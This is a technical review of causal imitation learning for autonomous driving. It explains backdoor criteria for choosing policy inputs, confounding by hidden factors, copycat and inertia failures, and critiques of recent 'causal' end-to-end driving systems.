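Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim work out when a learner can copy a whole sequence in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*. They start with a single decision, in which a driver responds to a car horn. F, B and S describe the cars in front, behind and to the side, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability:

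- Horn: H = F ⊕ B ⊕ S
- Action: A = H
- Reward: Y = ¬A ⊕ F ⊕ B ⊕ S

The driver always earns 1. A car without a microphone can do as well if its cameras cover every side, because it can infer from the other cars whether the horn sounded. Without side cameras, S is hidden. F and B alone give no information about the horn, so every policy averages 0.5.

A drone films the cars on every side, so this problem wouldn't show up in the footage. The engineer has to choose inputs available in both the recordings and the deployed car.

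### How a later action can cancel an early mistake

One of the paper's two-action diagrams fits a lane change in front of the driver, with some simplification:

```
U ──────────► Z ────────┐
│                       │
▼                       ▼
A₁ ───► W ───► A₂ ────► Y
```

U is the lead car's indicator, which the footage doesn't show. A₁ is a light touch on the brakes, W is the small dip in speed that follows, and A₂ is full braking. Z is the lead car crossing the lane marking, which happens between A₁ and A₂. The reward Y depends on whether the driver brakes fully when the lead car moves over.

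Suppose the indicator is on in 20% of approaches. The driver touches the brakes in exactly those approaches and, having begun to slow down, goes on to brake fully. The lead car moves over whenever it has indicated, and never otherwise. (The numbers are invented.)

A clone can't see the indicator, so it touches the brakes at random in 20% of approaches. If its second decision depends on the dip in speed, it responds to its own random choice. It then fails to brake fully for a merging car in 16% of all approaches (0.2 × 0.8) and brakes fully when no car is merging in another 16%. If its second decision depends on the lead car's movement instead, it brakes fully exactly when it should, and a mistaken first touch does no harm.

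Both inputs predict full braking perfectly in the recordings, so an engineer who compared the two clones on that data would find no difference.

### The sequential π-backdoor criterion

Kumor and colleagues give a criterion that finds the right inputs. The engineer chooses a set of inputs for each action from the variables recorded before it. To check an action, the engineer redraws the causal diagram so that every later action depends only on the inputs chosen for it. The sets satisfy the *sequential π-backdoor criterion* if every action meets at least one of these conditions in its redrawn diagram:

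- Its inputs block every backdoor path between the action and the reward.
- The action no longer affects the reward.

The learner can then match the driver by copying the driver's probabilities for each action given its chosen inputs. Because the choice of inputs for a late action changes the diagram for earlier ones, the check runs backwards. In the braking example, it goes like this:

1. Start with A₂. Its only backdoor path is A₂ ← W ← A₁ ← U → Z → Y, and any of W, A₁ and Z would block it.
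2. Try W as the input for A₂. A₁ still affects the reward through W and A₂, and its own backdoor path A₁ ← U → Z → Y is open. Z would block that path, but the lead car hasn't moved yet when the first decision is due. The check fails, and it fails in the same way with A₁ as the input.
3. Try Z instead. The arrow from W to A₂ disappears from the redrawn diagram, so A₁ no longer affects the reward and meets the second condition.

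The clone touches the brakes as often overall as the driver does, and brakes fully as often as the driver does given the lead car's movement. The single-decision criterion would have rejected A₁, and therefore the whole sequence.

Whether a policy can match the driver depends as much on the timing of events as on the arrows in the causal diagram. If the lead car crossed the marking only after A₂, no recorded input would carry information about the indicator before that decision, and no policy would be guaranteed to match the driver.

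The proof that the criterion is sufficient follows the same backward order. Replacing the driver's last action with the clone's leaves the distribution of rewards unchanged, so the same step can then be applied to the action before it. The researchers also prove that the criterion is necessary. If no choice of inputs satisfies it, imitation fails in at least one model that fits the diagram. Their algorithm finds suitable inputs in polynomial time, without trying every combination. For the late actions, it chooses inputs that cut off as many earlier variables as possible from the reward.

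An older backdoor criterion for sequences, which was designed for estimating effects, can approve a sequence that no learner can copy. For example, let U₁ and U₂ be hidden coin tosses:

- A₁ = U₁
- Z = U₁ ⊕ U₂
- A₂ = Z
- Y = ¬(A₁ ⊕ A₂ ⊕ U₂)

Each coin toss appears twice in the driver's reward and cancels out, so the driver always earns 1. The clone has to choose A₁ without seeing U₁, so its first action can't cancel the U₁ that Z still contains, and its reward averages 0.5 whatever it does next.

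In the braking example, the second decision can make up for a mistake in the first only because the first touch on the brakes affects the reward solely through the second decision. On a real road, slowing down early also changes the gap, which adds an arrow from W to Y. A₁ then affects the reward whatever inputs the engineer chooses for A₂, so the check fails.

### Random models and altered highD data

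To test the criterion, Kumor and colleagues generated 10,000 random models for each of four diagrams and trained clones with different inputs. The table shows the average difference between the driver's mean reward and the clone's, in percent.

| Diagram | Sequential criterion | Single-decision criterion | Recorded inputs the driver used | All recorded inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recorded input is misleading | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
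| A needed input isn't one the driver used | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| The needed input arrives after the first action | 0.04 | Not imitable | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| No policy is guaranteed to match | Not imitable | Not imitable | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Differences of 0.04 or 0.05 are sampling noise, so the criterion's results are consistent with the theorems. Both of the usual rules for choosing inputs failed on some diagrams.

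The published entries have percent signs, although the caption gives no unit. If the reward runs from 0 to 1, the largest average error, 0.27%, is 0.0027. The wrong inputs therefore caused very little error in a typical random model, much as naive cloning did in the single-decision simulations of Zhang and colleagues. But errors varied widely between models, with a standard deviation of 0.40% for the entry with the largest average.

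The researchers also built a model in which choosing the wrong inputs greatly worsens the imitator's performance, and altered highD data to fit it. They trained a neural network for each action. The networks given inputs chosen by the sequential criterion earned nearly as much reward as the driver, while those given other inputs did not. This confirms that the criterion works with continuous data and trained networks. Because the causal structure was synthetic and deliberately adversarial, the test doesn't measure how often the problem occurs in real highway footage.

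### Why the current traffic situation isn't enough

Ruan and Di apply the same idea to an ongoing drive, with a reward at every step. Write Sₜ for the state (the recorded speeds, positions and gaps), Aₜ for the action and Rₜ for the reward. Their diagram adds several hidden causes:

- Vehicle lights affect the driver's action.
- The driver's skill affects every action that the driver takes.
- The road surface affects both the state and the reward.
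- Other drivers' actions affect the next state.

The driver's previous action also affects the current one, for instance because a driver who has started braking tends to continue.

An imitator would normally use only the current state as its input. This blocks the path Aₜ ← Sₜ → Rₜ, but it opens another one, because the current state is a collider:

Aₜ ← Aₜ₋₁ → Sₜ ← road surface → Rₜ

Suppose a car has come unusually close to the one ahead. This may be because the driver hardly braked a moment ago, but if the driver braked hard, the road is probably slippery. Drivers who were braking hard are usually still braking, so at the same small gap, drivers brake more often when the road is slippery. A clone that sees only the gap can copy how often drivers brake at that distance, but unlike them, it won't brake more often when the road is slippery.

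Adding the previous action as an input blocks this path but opens a further one, since the previous action is itself a collider:

Aₜ ← skill → Aₜ₋₁ ← Sₜ₋₁ → Sₜ ← road surface → Rₜ

Adding the previous state blocks that path too, so the imitator needs the current state, the previous state and the previous action. In Ruan and Di's binary example, the driver earns the full reward at every step, and the right action after the first step is always to repeat the previous one. An imitator with all three inputs can match the driver from the second step on, but one that sees only the current state can't. A causally confused policy also repeats the last action, so researchers disagree about using past actions as inputs.

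The solution assumes that the road surface affects the state and the reward but has no direct effect on the driver's action. If drivers brake earlier when they feel the wheels slip, the diagram needs an arrow from the road surface to the action. That arrow opens the path Aₜ ← road surface → Rₜ, and even conditioning on all past states and actions might not block it.

The check also covers only the reward at the same step, although braking matters mostly for its effect on later steps. If a tail light comes on because the lead car is braking, the braking affects both the driver's action and the next gap. Ruan and Di train their policy by adversarial imitation, so it must also reproduce the driver's states, which it may be unable to do without seeing the light.

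### Car-following and NGSIM results

In the adversarial version, the policy and the classifier both receive the current state, the previous state and the previous action. Ruan and Di compared this version with other imitators in a simulated car-following task and on NGSIM's recordings of US 101. In the simulation, the "driver" was a policy trained on the true reward, which combined safety, comfort and efficiency. For this task, the table gives each imitator's average total reward, scaled so that the driver gets 1.0. For NGSIM, it gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the imitator's actions and the driver's, where lower is better.

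| Method | Car-following score | NGSIM acceleration | NGSIM turn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.281 | 0.677 | 0.174 |
| Adversarial imitation, current state | 0.196 | 0.412 | 0.872 |
| Adversarial imitation, two steps (causal) | 0.892 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Adversarial imitation, three steps | 0.592 | 0.291 | 0.084 |
| Adversarial imitation, recurrent network | 0.238 | 0.088 | 0.313 |

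The two-step policy also stayed closest to the drivers' recorded positions and speeds over 20 seconds, and it was less prone to collisions, hard braking and leaving the road.

These large improvements may not be due to the diagram. Two successive states show how quickly the lead car is slowing down, while a single state with only speeds and a gap does not. In the car-following task, the tail light was on whenever the lead car braked, so the second state gave the imitator most of the information it would have got from the light. Blocking the path through the road surface could also have helped, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

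The diagram also doesn't explain why the three-step policy did so much worse. Its inputs include all of the two-step policy's inputs and block the same paths. The drop from 0.892 to 0.592 probably occurred because the larger network is hard to train, though Ruan and Di conclude only that more history doesn't guarantee a better result.

On US 101 the road surface is an even less likely explanation. The recordings cover 45 minutes of one June day on one stretch of road, so grip can hardly have varied from car to car. Some other hidden factor may have affected both the state and the reward, but nobody has identified one.

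### What replayed traffic leaves unproved

Nobody recorded how well the NGSIM drivers met their own goals, so Ruan and Di measured similarity to the drivers instead of reward. The divergence in the table compares only the overall mix of actions. The clone in the earlier indicator example, which brakes at random in 26% of cases, would get a perfect score of 0 because its mix of actions matches the drivers'. The errors in position and speed are more informative because they depend on taking the right action at the right time.

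During the test, the other cars follow their recorded paths, but the simulator brakes them when they would otherwise hit the policy's car. Those paths reflect how the other drivers reacted to the human whom the policy has replaced. If the policy pulls out too early, the simulator may brake the car behind and record no collision, even if a real driver would not have reacted in time. The test can therefore show that the policy drives much like the recorded humans, but not that real traffic would respond well to it.

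Ruan and Di also drew the diagram by hand, and only part of it can be checked against the footage. In an ordinary *Markov decision process*, the standard model of sequential decisions, the driver's action depends only on the current state, so earlier states and actions shouldn't help predict the action. If they do, the ordinary model is wrong. But many other diagrams would also fit that result, including ones in which the driver reacts to a slippery road and the two-step inputs are not enough.

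### Inferring the reward

A cloned policy that matches the driver also reproduces the driver's faults. *Inverse reinforcement learning* can do better because it infers what reward the driver may have been pursuing, then trains a policy to maximise it. *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adapts this method to settings with hidden causes.

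Their first example has none. The driver chooses between two actions at random and averages a reward of 0.5. The learner isn't given the exact reward function, only that action 1 raises the reward when the recorded situation Z is 0 and lowers it when Z is 1. So it can ignore the driver's choices, choose the opposite of Z and get a reward of 1.

The researchers then add a car horn and the wind, neither of which a drone records:

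- Z = horn ⊕ wind
- A = horn
- Y = ¬A ⊕ Z ⊕ wind

The driver hears the horn and always earns 1, so both actions appear to earn 1 in every situation in the recordings. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a constant reward, under which every policy looks equally good, and the policy it returns earns only 0.5 on average.

The causal method looks for the policy that does best in the worst case:

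min over π, max over M of { E_M[Y] − E_M[Y | do(π)] }

M ranges over all models that fit the diagram, the recordings and what the engineer knows about the reward. The expression in brackets is the driver's advantage over the policy. If the largest advantage across these models is zero or negative, the policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as the driver.

To calculate this, the learner uses a *minimal* set of inputs that satisfies the sequential criterion, meaning that removing any input would break the criterion. Cloning can work with some unnecessary inputs because it reproduces the driver's probabilities exactly. A policy that tries to improve on the driver departs from those probabilities, and the effect of that change may not be identifiable if the set includes an unnecessary input. With a minimal set, the learner can compute from the recordings how often any policy would meet each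 situation and take each action. Existing algorithms, including adversarial imitation, can then solve the problem. The method also works without a backdoor set if the policy's reward is identifiable in another way, such as with the front-door formula.

Ruan and colleagues tested the method with speeds and accelerations from highD and a constructed reward. The learner was also given the constraint that the expected reward was monotone, so increasing an input never switched between raising and lowering it. The causal inverse method did best, causal cloning matched the driver, and the ordinary versions of both did worse than the driver. In a separate simulation of driving dynamics with Ruan and Di's two-step inputs, the causal inverse method matched the driver's performance.

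Any improvement on the driver comes from the added knowledge about the reward. An engineer may well know, for example, that a larger safety margin is better, other things being equal. But the guarantee holds only for rewards that fit the engineer's assumptions, so a wrong assumption can produce a policy that departs from good human driving.

### When no set of inputs is enough

The two-step inputs fail if the driver reacts to hidden road conditions that also affect the reward. *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines what a learner can still achieve in that case. It uses *partial identification*, which calculates a range for an effect when the recordings don't determine its exact value.

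Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. In a given situation, the driver chooses action a in a share p of cases and earns r on average in those cases. Then:

p × r ≤ E[Y | do(a)] ≤ p × r + (1 − p)

The recordings show the reward for action a only when the driver chose it. When the driver chose another action, the reward for a could have been anything from 0 to 1. In the indicator example, applying the formula to merges instead of rewards gives the same range as before, with the chance of a merge without braking between 0.026 and 0.286.

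The lower limit means that no policy for a single decision is guaranteed to match the driver's average reward, which is the sum of p × r over all actions. In the worst case, setting an action earns only that action's p × r. A policy that chooses among the actions then earns a weighted average of these values, which is less than their sum. If a driver chooses each of two actions half the time and always earns 1, a learner may earn only 0.5 from either action, as in the tail-light example.

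Ruan and colleagues prove a similar result for sequences. If hidden factors affect the driver's action as well as both the reward and the next state, there is a model that fits the recordings and in which every policy does worse than the driver from every state. On a highway, unrecorded braking by the lead car can affect the next state and unrecorded grip can affect the reward, so the result covers a realistic combination of the problems in drone footage.

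They offer an algorithm for each of the two cases in between. If the hidden factor affects only the action and the reward, the first algorithm trains the policy on a pessimistic reward, which is the classifier's signal multiplied by the driver's probability of taking each action. This discourages actions that drivers rarely took in a given state. If the hidden factor affects only the action and the next state, the second algorithm trains the policy against the worst next-state probabilities that fit the recordings.

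Both guarantees apply only if the driver's worst-case advantage is zero or below. The argument for a single decision shows that this is normally impossible when the reward has a hidden cause. Over a sequence, the policy can succeed only by steering towards states where even the pessimistic reward is high.

In a driving simulation with a hidden road condition, the first algorithm consistently earned a higher average reward over 100 trajectories than cloning and ordinary adversarial imitation. The comparison shows that pessimism helped, but it doesn't show that the policy matched the driver. The second algorithm was tested on medical records, so its usefulness for driving is unknown.

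These algorithms don't need a full causal diagram, but the engineer still has to know whether hidden factors affect the reward, the next state or both.

### Tasks with hundreds of steps

A two-minute drive has 1,200 steps at ten decisions a second. Applying the sequential criterion to a diagram of that length produces input sets that grow with every step. In their 2026 technical report, Tagor and colleagues at Columbia's Causal Artificial Intelligence Lab make the calculation manageable by assuming that no cause acts directly across more than k steps and that the same causal structure repeats throughout the task. The engineer can then solve a diagram of k + 1 steps and reuse the answer as a sliding window. Ruan and Di's inputs amount to a window that reaches back one step.

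The researchers tested this on simulated robots in mazes, not on driving. With a four-legged robot, causal cloning reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in the smaller maze and 71.2% in the larger one. With a humanoid robot in a maze, it reached 30.8%. Its performance fell because small errors added up over the longer routes. Causal adversarial imitation fell from 84.6% to 13.1% and then to 0% across the same three tests, because the robot had to find most of the route by itself before the classifier could give useful feedback on the later parts.

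Tagor and colleagues therefore combined the causal inputs with two methods that estimate the long-term value of each action and learn from both stored demonstrations and the robot's own attempts. These reached about 90% of the expert's success rate, averaged over four mazes. History windows of one to ten steps worked best in the larger maze for the four-legged robot. Most methods did much worse with no history or with 100 steps.

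Versions that used every recorded input almost never succeeded. But they earned nearly the same returns as the causal versions while the hidden wind or tremors followed the same pattern as in the demonstrations, and their returns collapsed only when that pattern changed. An engineer who tested a driving policy under the same conditions as the original footage could therefore miss the problem.

The assumption about k steps may also be hard to satisfy on a road. A driver's skill affects every action throughout a trip, and a wet surface can last just as long, so neither is limited to a few steps.

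## Why a car's own past motion misleads the learner

Causal confusion can mislead a learner even when the recording contains everything the driver reacted to. When this happens in driving, the learner usually relies wrongly on the car's own recent motion, which is a result of the driver's earlier choices.

If a driver switches between coasting and braking every two seconds, footage recorded at 10 frames per second shows each action for 20 frames in a row. A policy that repeats the action from the previous frame is right in 19 out of 20 frames, or 95%, but wrong in every frame where the driver switches. It therefore scores very well on an *open-loop test*, which compares predicted actions with recorded ones. It fails quickly in a *closed-loop test*, which lets the policy drive, because a car that starts out coasting never brakes.

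Training can favour a policy that always repeats the last action over one that responds to traffic. Suppose the driver switches actions in 5% of frames, and the recording shows a sign of change, such as a shrinking gap, in 60% of those frames and 6% of the others (invented numbers). A policy that switches only when the sign appears matches the driver in 92.3% of frames, including 60% of the switches. Behaviour cloning still favours repeating the last action, which misses every switch but matches the driver in 95% of frames.

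Deleting the column for the previous action doesn't solve the problem. Two successive positions give a speed and three give an acceleration, so any learner with a short history of positions can still recover the previous action. In highD, the smoothed acceleration also contains a little information about the next action.

### The dashboard light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. Two identical networks learn to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, but the dashboard is masked for one of them. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks fit the recordings well, but the one that sees the light learns to brake when the light is on. Because the light comes on only after braking has begun, this network brakes too late or not at all on the road. The masked network has to learn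 to brake in response to a pedestrian ahead, and it drives well.

The dashboard light is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues also ran experiments in which they added the previous action to a policy's inputs. They used MountainCar (a car that must build up momentum to climb a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and three Atari games. In the Atari games, a number in the corner of the screen showed the previous action. All the policies, with or without the extra input, had almost no error on demonstrations kept out of training. But the policies with the extra input needed far more demonstrations to earn the same reward as the others, or never earned it. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the prediction error and the reward.

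An earlier driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* compared a policy that received the car's past positions with one that didn't. The policy with the history predicted held-out recordings better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 against 0.989. But when the policies drove, the one without the history went nearly twice as far and averaged 3.38 collisions, compared with 6.49 for the other. Both collision counts varied widely, so their exact ratio means little, but the policies clearly ranked differently in open-loop prediction and closed-loop driving.

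### Searching for the driver's real reasons

If a recording has n variables, each of them either causes the driver's action or doesn't, which gives 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. With 30 variables that is more than a billion, too many to train a separate policy for each. The method of de Haan and colleagues covers them all with one network:

1. For each training example, pick a random subset of the inputs, set the rest to zero, and tell the network which inputs it has. The network learns a policy for every subset.
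2. Try out some subsets and give each a score.
3. Fit a linear regression that assigns one weight to each input, so that the search has to estimate only n weights instead of 2ⁿ scores.
4. Try more subsets, favouring inputs with high weights, and finally keep the best subset.

The scores can come from trial runs or from an expert. In a trial run, the network acts on one subset of inputs for a whole episode, and the researchers record the total reward. To use an expert, they collect the situations where the candidate policies disagree most, ask the expert what to do in them, and score each subset by how well it predicts the answers.

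The recordings alone may not be enough to choose between the subsets. In MountainCar, the two real causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, while the by-product shared 0.654 bits, which is higher than the figure for one of the causes. A standard statistical test measures how much information each variable adds once the previous state and action are known. It gave 0.013 and 0.019 bits for the causes and 0.027 for the by-product, so it would have found no causes. The test fails because the car's position and speed are fully determined by the previous state and action, so they add no new information.

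With trial runs, the search recovered most of the lost reward on MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes and identified the correct inputs. Adversarial imitation did equally well on Hopper but needed about 1,500 episodes. The search also worked in the Atari games, but only with trial runs, because expert queries didn't help there. It matched a policy without the added number in two of the three games. On the simpler tasks, where queries did help, the search needed far fewer of them than DAgger, a widely used method that asks an expert for the right action in situations the learner gets into. DAgger took hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

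The method also needs each input to represent one thing. Mixing the MountainCar inputs together with a random rotation lowered the reward from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries (closer to zero is better). Speeds and gaps from highD meet this requirement better than camera images do.

But highway footage allows neither trial runs nor expert queries, because trial runs need a reward and somewhere to drive, and the filmed drivers are no longer available to question. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs neither. It chooses the state in which each demonstration starts and uses the results to decide which inputs to mask. The method was tested on two simple control tasks. It could be used with volunteers in a driving simulator, but not with cars that a drone has already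 filmed.

### Failing to restart

The car's current speed alone can cause the same problem. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained networks on demonstrations by an automated driver in the CARLA simulator. Each network received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. A car waiting at a red light stays still for many frames and moves off in only one, so in the data a speed of zero almost always goes with no acceleration. The trained car may therefore stay stopped after the light turns green.

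They call this the *inertia problem* and count a failure when the car stands still with no throttle for at least the last 8 seconds before time runs out. The share of these failures rose with the amount of training data, and in most scenarios the best results came from 10 hours of driving rather than 50 or 100. Extra hours of ordinary driving add many more frames of waiting than of moving off.

A car can't tell whether to speed up or slow down without knowing its speed, so Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input and also trained the network to predict speed from the image. This pushes the network to represent visible reasons for driving at that speed, such as a clear road or the colour of a traffic light. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars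 still failed to restart after stopping. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that a few such failures also remain in later work that explicitly trains the network to predict whether to stop or go. In traffic, the movement of other vehicles can prompt a stuck car to set off.

A highway policy would face this problem mainly in traffic jams. NGSIM has plenty of slow traffic from which a policy could learn the error, while highD has little.

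### Copycat policies

A *copycat* policy infers the driver's previous action from past observations and repeats it. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) expect this when successive actions are strongly correlated and past observations reveal them. They checked by predicting each action from the nine before it. In all six simulated robot tasks, the actions of a clone, a policy trained to imitate the expert, were easier to predict this way than the expert's own. On Hopper, the squared error was 0.0011 for the clone and 0.0086 for the expert, so the clone repeated itself more. Another clone, controlling a simulated runner, never started to move.

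The experiments hid the robots' velocities from the learner, so it had good reason to use past observations. A single observation didn't show how fast a robot was moving, just as a single photograph of a road doesn't show how fast the cars are going. The table gives average rewards for three of the six tasks.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, current observation only | 275 | 363 | −38 |
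| Cloning, current and previous observation | 293 | 592 | 820 |
| The same with random dropping of the past | 223 | 283 | 406 |
| Adversarial removal of past-action information | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| DAgger with 1,000 expert queries | 1,120 | 2,170 | 1,270 |
| Expert | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

History helped in all three tasks even without a remedy, so the past contained information that these policies needed.

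### How the remedies work and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to hide the past motion at random during training, as Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale did in ChauffeurNet, a driving system from 2018. When the past is hidden, the network has to predict the action from the traffic. But it still learns to use the past in the other examples, and the past is always available when the car drives. De Haan and colleagues found that this method helped on MountainCar and Hopper but did much worse than their search. In tests by Wen and colleagues, it did worse than ordinary cloning with history, as the table shows. They suggest it suits tasks where a single input reveals the past action, which wasn't true of theirs. Hiding the past more often would weaken the shortcut further but also discard more useful information.

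*Adversarial removal* is more selective. One network turns the observations into an internal summary, a second uses the summary to choose the action, and a third, the adversary, uses it to predict the previous action. The first network is penalized whenever the adversary succeeds. A summary that predicts the current action well usually reveals the previous one too, so removing all information about the previous action would also remove information needed to choose the current one. Wen and colleagues therefore also give the adversary the driver's current action, which limits the penalty to what the summary reveals about the previous action beyond what the current action already does.

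When a driver switches from coasting to braking, the adversary could recover "coasting" from the summary if it stored the last action, even though the current action is "braking", and the first network would be penalized. In most other frames the two actions are the same, so the adversary gains nothing from the summary. On Hopper, the error in predicting the expert's next action was 0.0009 for ordinary cloning with history, 0.0095 with this adversary and 0.0146 with one trained to remove everything. But this adversary earned the highest reward, followed by the one trained to remove everything and then ordinary cloning.

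The full method also limits the total amount of information in the summary. It needs no expert or simulator during training, but its three networks have partly opposing objectives and need careful tuning. Its performance on Hopper still fell well short of the expert's, and Wen and colleagues say that the improvement with images wasn't yet significant. Two years later, Chuang, Yang and colleagues reported that a different architecture works with images, including in CARLA (*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, 2022).

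Another option is to give more weight to the frames where the action changes, as *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) proposes. If the 5% of decision frames in the opening example count as much in total as the other 95%, the policy that always repeats the last action scores 50% and the one that responds to the sign scores 77%, so training now favors the second. This method takes little extra computation and needs only the footage, but it distorts the probabilities that the learner copies. The driver switches in 34% of cases when the sign appears, but in the reweighted data the figure is 91%. A clone trained this way may brake for every small change in the gap. Noise in the recorded accelerations also produces false changes, which is a serious drawback with NGSIM.

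*Gaze supervision* trains the network to predict the driver's action and to focus its attention where the driver was looking, such as on the car ahead. This requires gaze records from an eye tracker in the demonstration car, which drone footage can't supply. Gaze is also an imperfect guide to causes, because drivers look at many things that don't change what they do, including the speedometer.

### Whether feedback explains the failure

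Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the causal explanation. In de Haan and colleagues' diagram, the previous state and action cause both the by-product and the current action. All the variables are recorded, so no cause is hidden. With unlimited data covering every situation, and a network flexible enough to represent the driver's policy, ordinary behaviour cloning would recover that policy.

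One explanation for the failure is covariate shift made worse by feedback. The car brakes once by mistake, that braking becomes an input to its next decision, and it brakes again. Within a second it is in a situation that no recorded driver was in. If a cloned policy makes errors at a rate ε in the driver's situations, its expected number of errors over T steps can grow as fast as T²ε. If the learner can ask an expert about the situations it gets into, the number grows only as Tε. For a two-minute drive with 1,200 decisions and an error rate of one in a thousand, Tε is 1.2, while T²ε is 1,440, which is more than the number of decisions.

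Spencer and colleagues show that carefully trained behaviour cloning does well on standard benchmarks. It scored 3,258 on Hopper, compared with the expert's 3,554, and slightly more than the expert on HalfCheetah. They also repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported that cloning did poorly, and got reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different networks. This suggests that some of the published failures came from poor training. Their results don't refute the copycat findings, because the standard benchmarks give the learner the velocities that Wen and colleagues removed.

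The objection to the word "confounder" is right, at least as this field normally uses it, because a car can copy its own past motion without any hidden common cause. But the condition that the data cover every situation is hard to meet on a highway. Attentive drivers don't keep coasting for a full second while the car ahead brakes hard, so the footage contains almost no examples of recovering from that, and more hours from the same drone would add few. In those rare situations, the traffic and the past action suggest different actions, and the recordings can't show which one the driver would follow. The two explanations can therefore both be true, since feedback takes the car into unfamiliar situations, where reliance on the wrong input determines what it does.

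Spencer and colleagues also accept that a hidden common cause would change their argument, because cloning would then fail even with unlimited data. Their remedy uses a simulator to correct for the shift, so it belongs with closed-loop training.

### When past actions belong among the inputs

Many of these experiments suggest hiding the past action from the learner. But Ruan and Di's causal diagram requires it as an input, and their two-step imitator performed better with it. Two small diagrams show why either choice can be right. In both, P is the driver's previous action, S is the current speeds and gap, A is the current action, and Y is the outcome.

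```
P ────────► A ────────► Y
│           ▲           ▲
│           │           │
└─────────► S ──────────┘
```

Drivers tend to continue what they were doing, so P has an arrow into A. The path A ← P → S → Y connects the action to the outcome, but conditioning on S blocks both this path and A ← S → Y. The learner can therefore leave P out. Its clone will brake at different moments from the driver, but equally often for the same speeds and gap, and its outcomes will have the same distribution.

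The other diagram adds W, a wet road that the footage doesn't record. (S still affects Y directly, although the drawing doesn't show that arrow.)

```
P ────────► A ────────► Y
│           ▲           ▲
│           │           │
└─────────► S ◄──────── W
```

The wet road adds the path A ← P → S ← W → Y. As in Ruan and Di's diagram, S is a collider on this path, so a learner that uses S also needs P.

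Suppose the footage has 100 moments with the same small gap to the car ahead. In 40 of them the road is wet and the driver had been braking hard, and in the other 60 it is dry and the driver had been coasting. If drivers repeat their last action 90% of the time, they brake in 90% of the wet moments and 10% of the dry ones. A clone that sees only the gap brakes 42% of the time on both wet and dry roads. If it also knows the previous action, it can match the drivers without detecting the water.

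In these diagrams, the learner needs P when the driver's current action depends on the previous one and something hidden affects both the current situation and the outcome. If either link is absent, the learner can do without P. If the driver also reacts directly to the wet road, P isn't enough.

A diagram can show which inputs a perfectly trained clone needs, but a real network may still take a shortcut. If the second diagram describes the road, the learner needs the past action but must also be kept from relying on it too much. The remedies above can make it harder for the learner to use the past action correctly. Random dropping hides P in some training examples, reweighting changes the probabilities that the clone must match, and the adversary may remove the information that distinguishes a wet road from a dry one. For highD, this is a reason to include the past action only where someone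 can name a plausible W, since all its recordings come from sunny days.

The learner has a separate reason to use history when it observes only part of the current state, as with the robots without velocities, because it needs past observations to work out what is missing. This reason is weaker if the data already include speeds and accelerations.

### What recent systems mean by "causal"

Several current driving systems are presented as solutions to causal confusion. They are *end-to-end* systems, in which a network turns sensor data directly into a planned path. None of the three below intervenes on the car's action in the sense used so far, though two use do-notation for other variables.

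Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, blame noise in the human driving that networks copy, such as when a driver sits slightly left of the lane's centre for no reason the sensors can detect. They replace each point of the recorded path with the nearest point on the lane's centreline, provided one is close enough. They also train the network to choose a lane and to keep away from the predicted positions of other vehicles. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulation benchmark, their system completed 48.64% of routes successfully and clearly beat the same network trained by imitation alone.

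Replacing each point on the driver's recorded path with the nearest centreline point changes the training target and involves no intervention. It may still reduce one kind of causal confusion. A driver who was left of centre a moment ago probably still is, so past motion helps predict the recorded path but not the centreline. The change helps much less with braking, because the new target keeps the driver's progress along the road. It slows down when the driver did, and the network can still predict this from the car's past speed. The lane treated as correct is also the one the driver ended up in, so if the driver changed lanes for an unrecorded reason, the network learns to copy the lane change without any information about the reason.

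Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closest to the formal theory in *CausalVAD*. They use the adjustment formula to try to make the planner learn P(plan | do(scene)) instead of P(plan | scene). The common cause in their diagram is hidden, so they construct a substitute for it. They run an existing driving network over all the training data, cluster its internal features for objects, map elements and other vehicles, and treat the cluster centres as the possible values of the hidden cause. Added modules then estimate which part of each feature is predictable from the context and subtract some of that part.

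The formula works only if the variable it sums over blocks every backdoor path. Clusters of features from the same sensor data can describe a type of scene, such as an intersection, but they can't recover what the sensors missed. The method also subtracts a learned estimate, whereas the formula averages over the common cause. The method is better described as making a network less dependent on associations between things that often occur together, such as pedestrians and strollers. That can be valuable, and the researchers report higher planning accuracy and better performance with biased or noisy data. They cite reliance on past motion as a motivation for their work, but none of the three sources of confounding they correct is the car's own history.

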